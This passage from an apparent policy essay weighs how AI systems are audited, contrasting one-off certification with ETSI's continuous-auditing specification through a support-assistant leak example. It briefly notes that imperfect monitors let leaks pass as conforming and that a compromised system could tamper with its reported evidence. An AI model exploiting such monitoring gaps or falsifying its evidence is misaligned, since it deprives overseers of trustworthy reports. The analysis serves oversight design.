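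The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much the source of the money alone mattered. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a company's risk process is adequate. But the same remedies are available for AI audits. A regulator or an industry fund could assign certifiers and pay them from a levy on sellers, and a second team could repeat a sample of the attack tests. Sellers could no longer pick a certifier that knows their technology, which is a real drawback when so few auditors understand AI.

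### Whether monitoring should replace certification before release

ETSI (2026) argues that one-off audits "are no longer sufficient" for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. In January 2026, it published an alternative, the technical specification *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems*. Under it, a company first decides which rules its system has to meet and turns each into something software can measure. The software then gathers evidence while the system runs and updates a record of whether the system still conforms. The company can do this by itself, bring in an outside assessor or seek certification.

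One of the specification's examples is a support-ticket assistant that might leak personal information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it sends 20,000 replies a day and its owner sets a limit of one leak per 10,000 replies. It could leak two customers' details every day and still conform. If the monitoring software detects only half of the leaks, the assistant could leak four customers' details a day and still appear to conform. Continuous measurement gives more recent evidence than a yearly audit, but someone still has to choose the limit and allow for the leaks the software misses.

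The case for checking before release is strongest where a failure does lasting harm. If the tunnel cameras missed a petrol tanker, monitoring would record the failure only after the tanker was in the tunnel. An attacker who takes over a system may also be able to tamper with the evidence it reports. ETSI can fairly answer that a certificate from last January gives little assurance about a model installed in June, and that a yearly visit would not have caught the tanker either.

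ETSI's introduction refers to "replacing static, periodic evaluations", but for high-risk systems in the EU that could only mean replacing the later audits, because the AI Act requires an assessment before the product goes on sale and monitoring afterwards. Monitoring alone makes more sense for a product such as a recipe chatbot, where a failure does little harm and the company can correct it the next day.

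Buyers would gain most from continuous checks if they could see the results. If an update made a bank's email assistant fail a check, the bank could switch the assistant off the same day instead of learning about the failure at the next annual audit. The bank would probably need a contract that gives it the right to see the results, because few sellers would report failures voluntarily.
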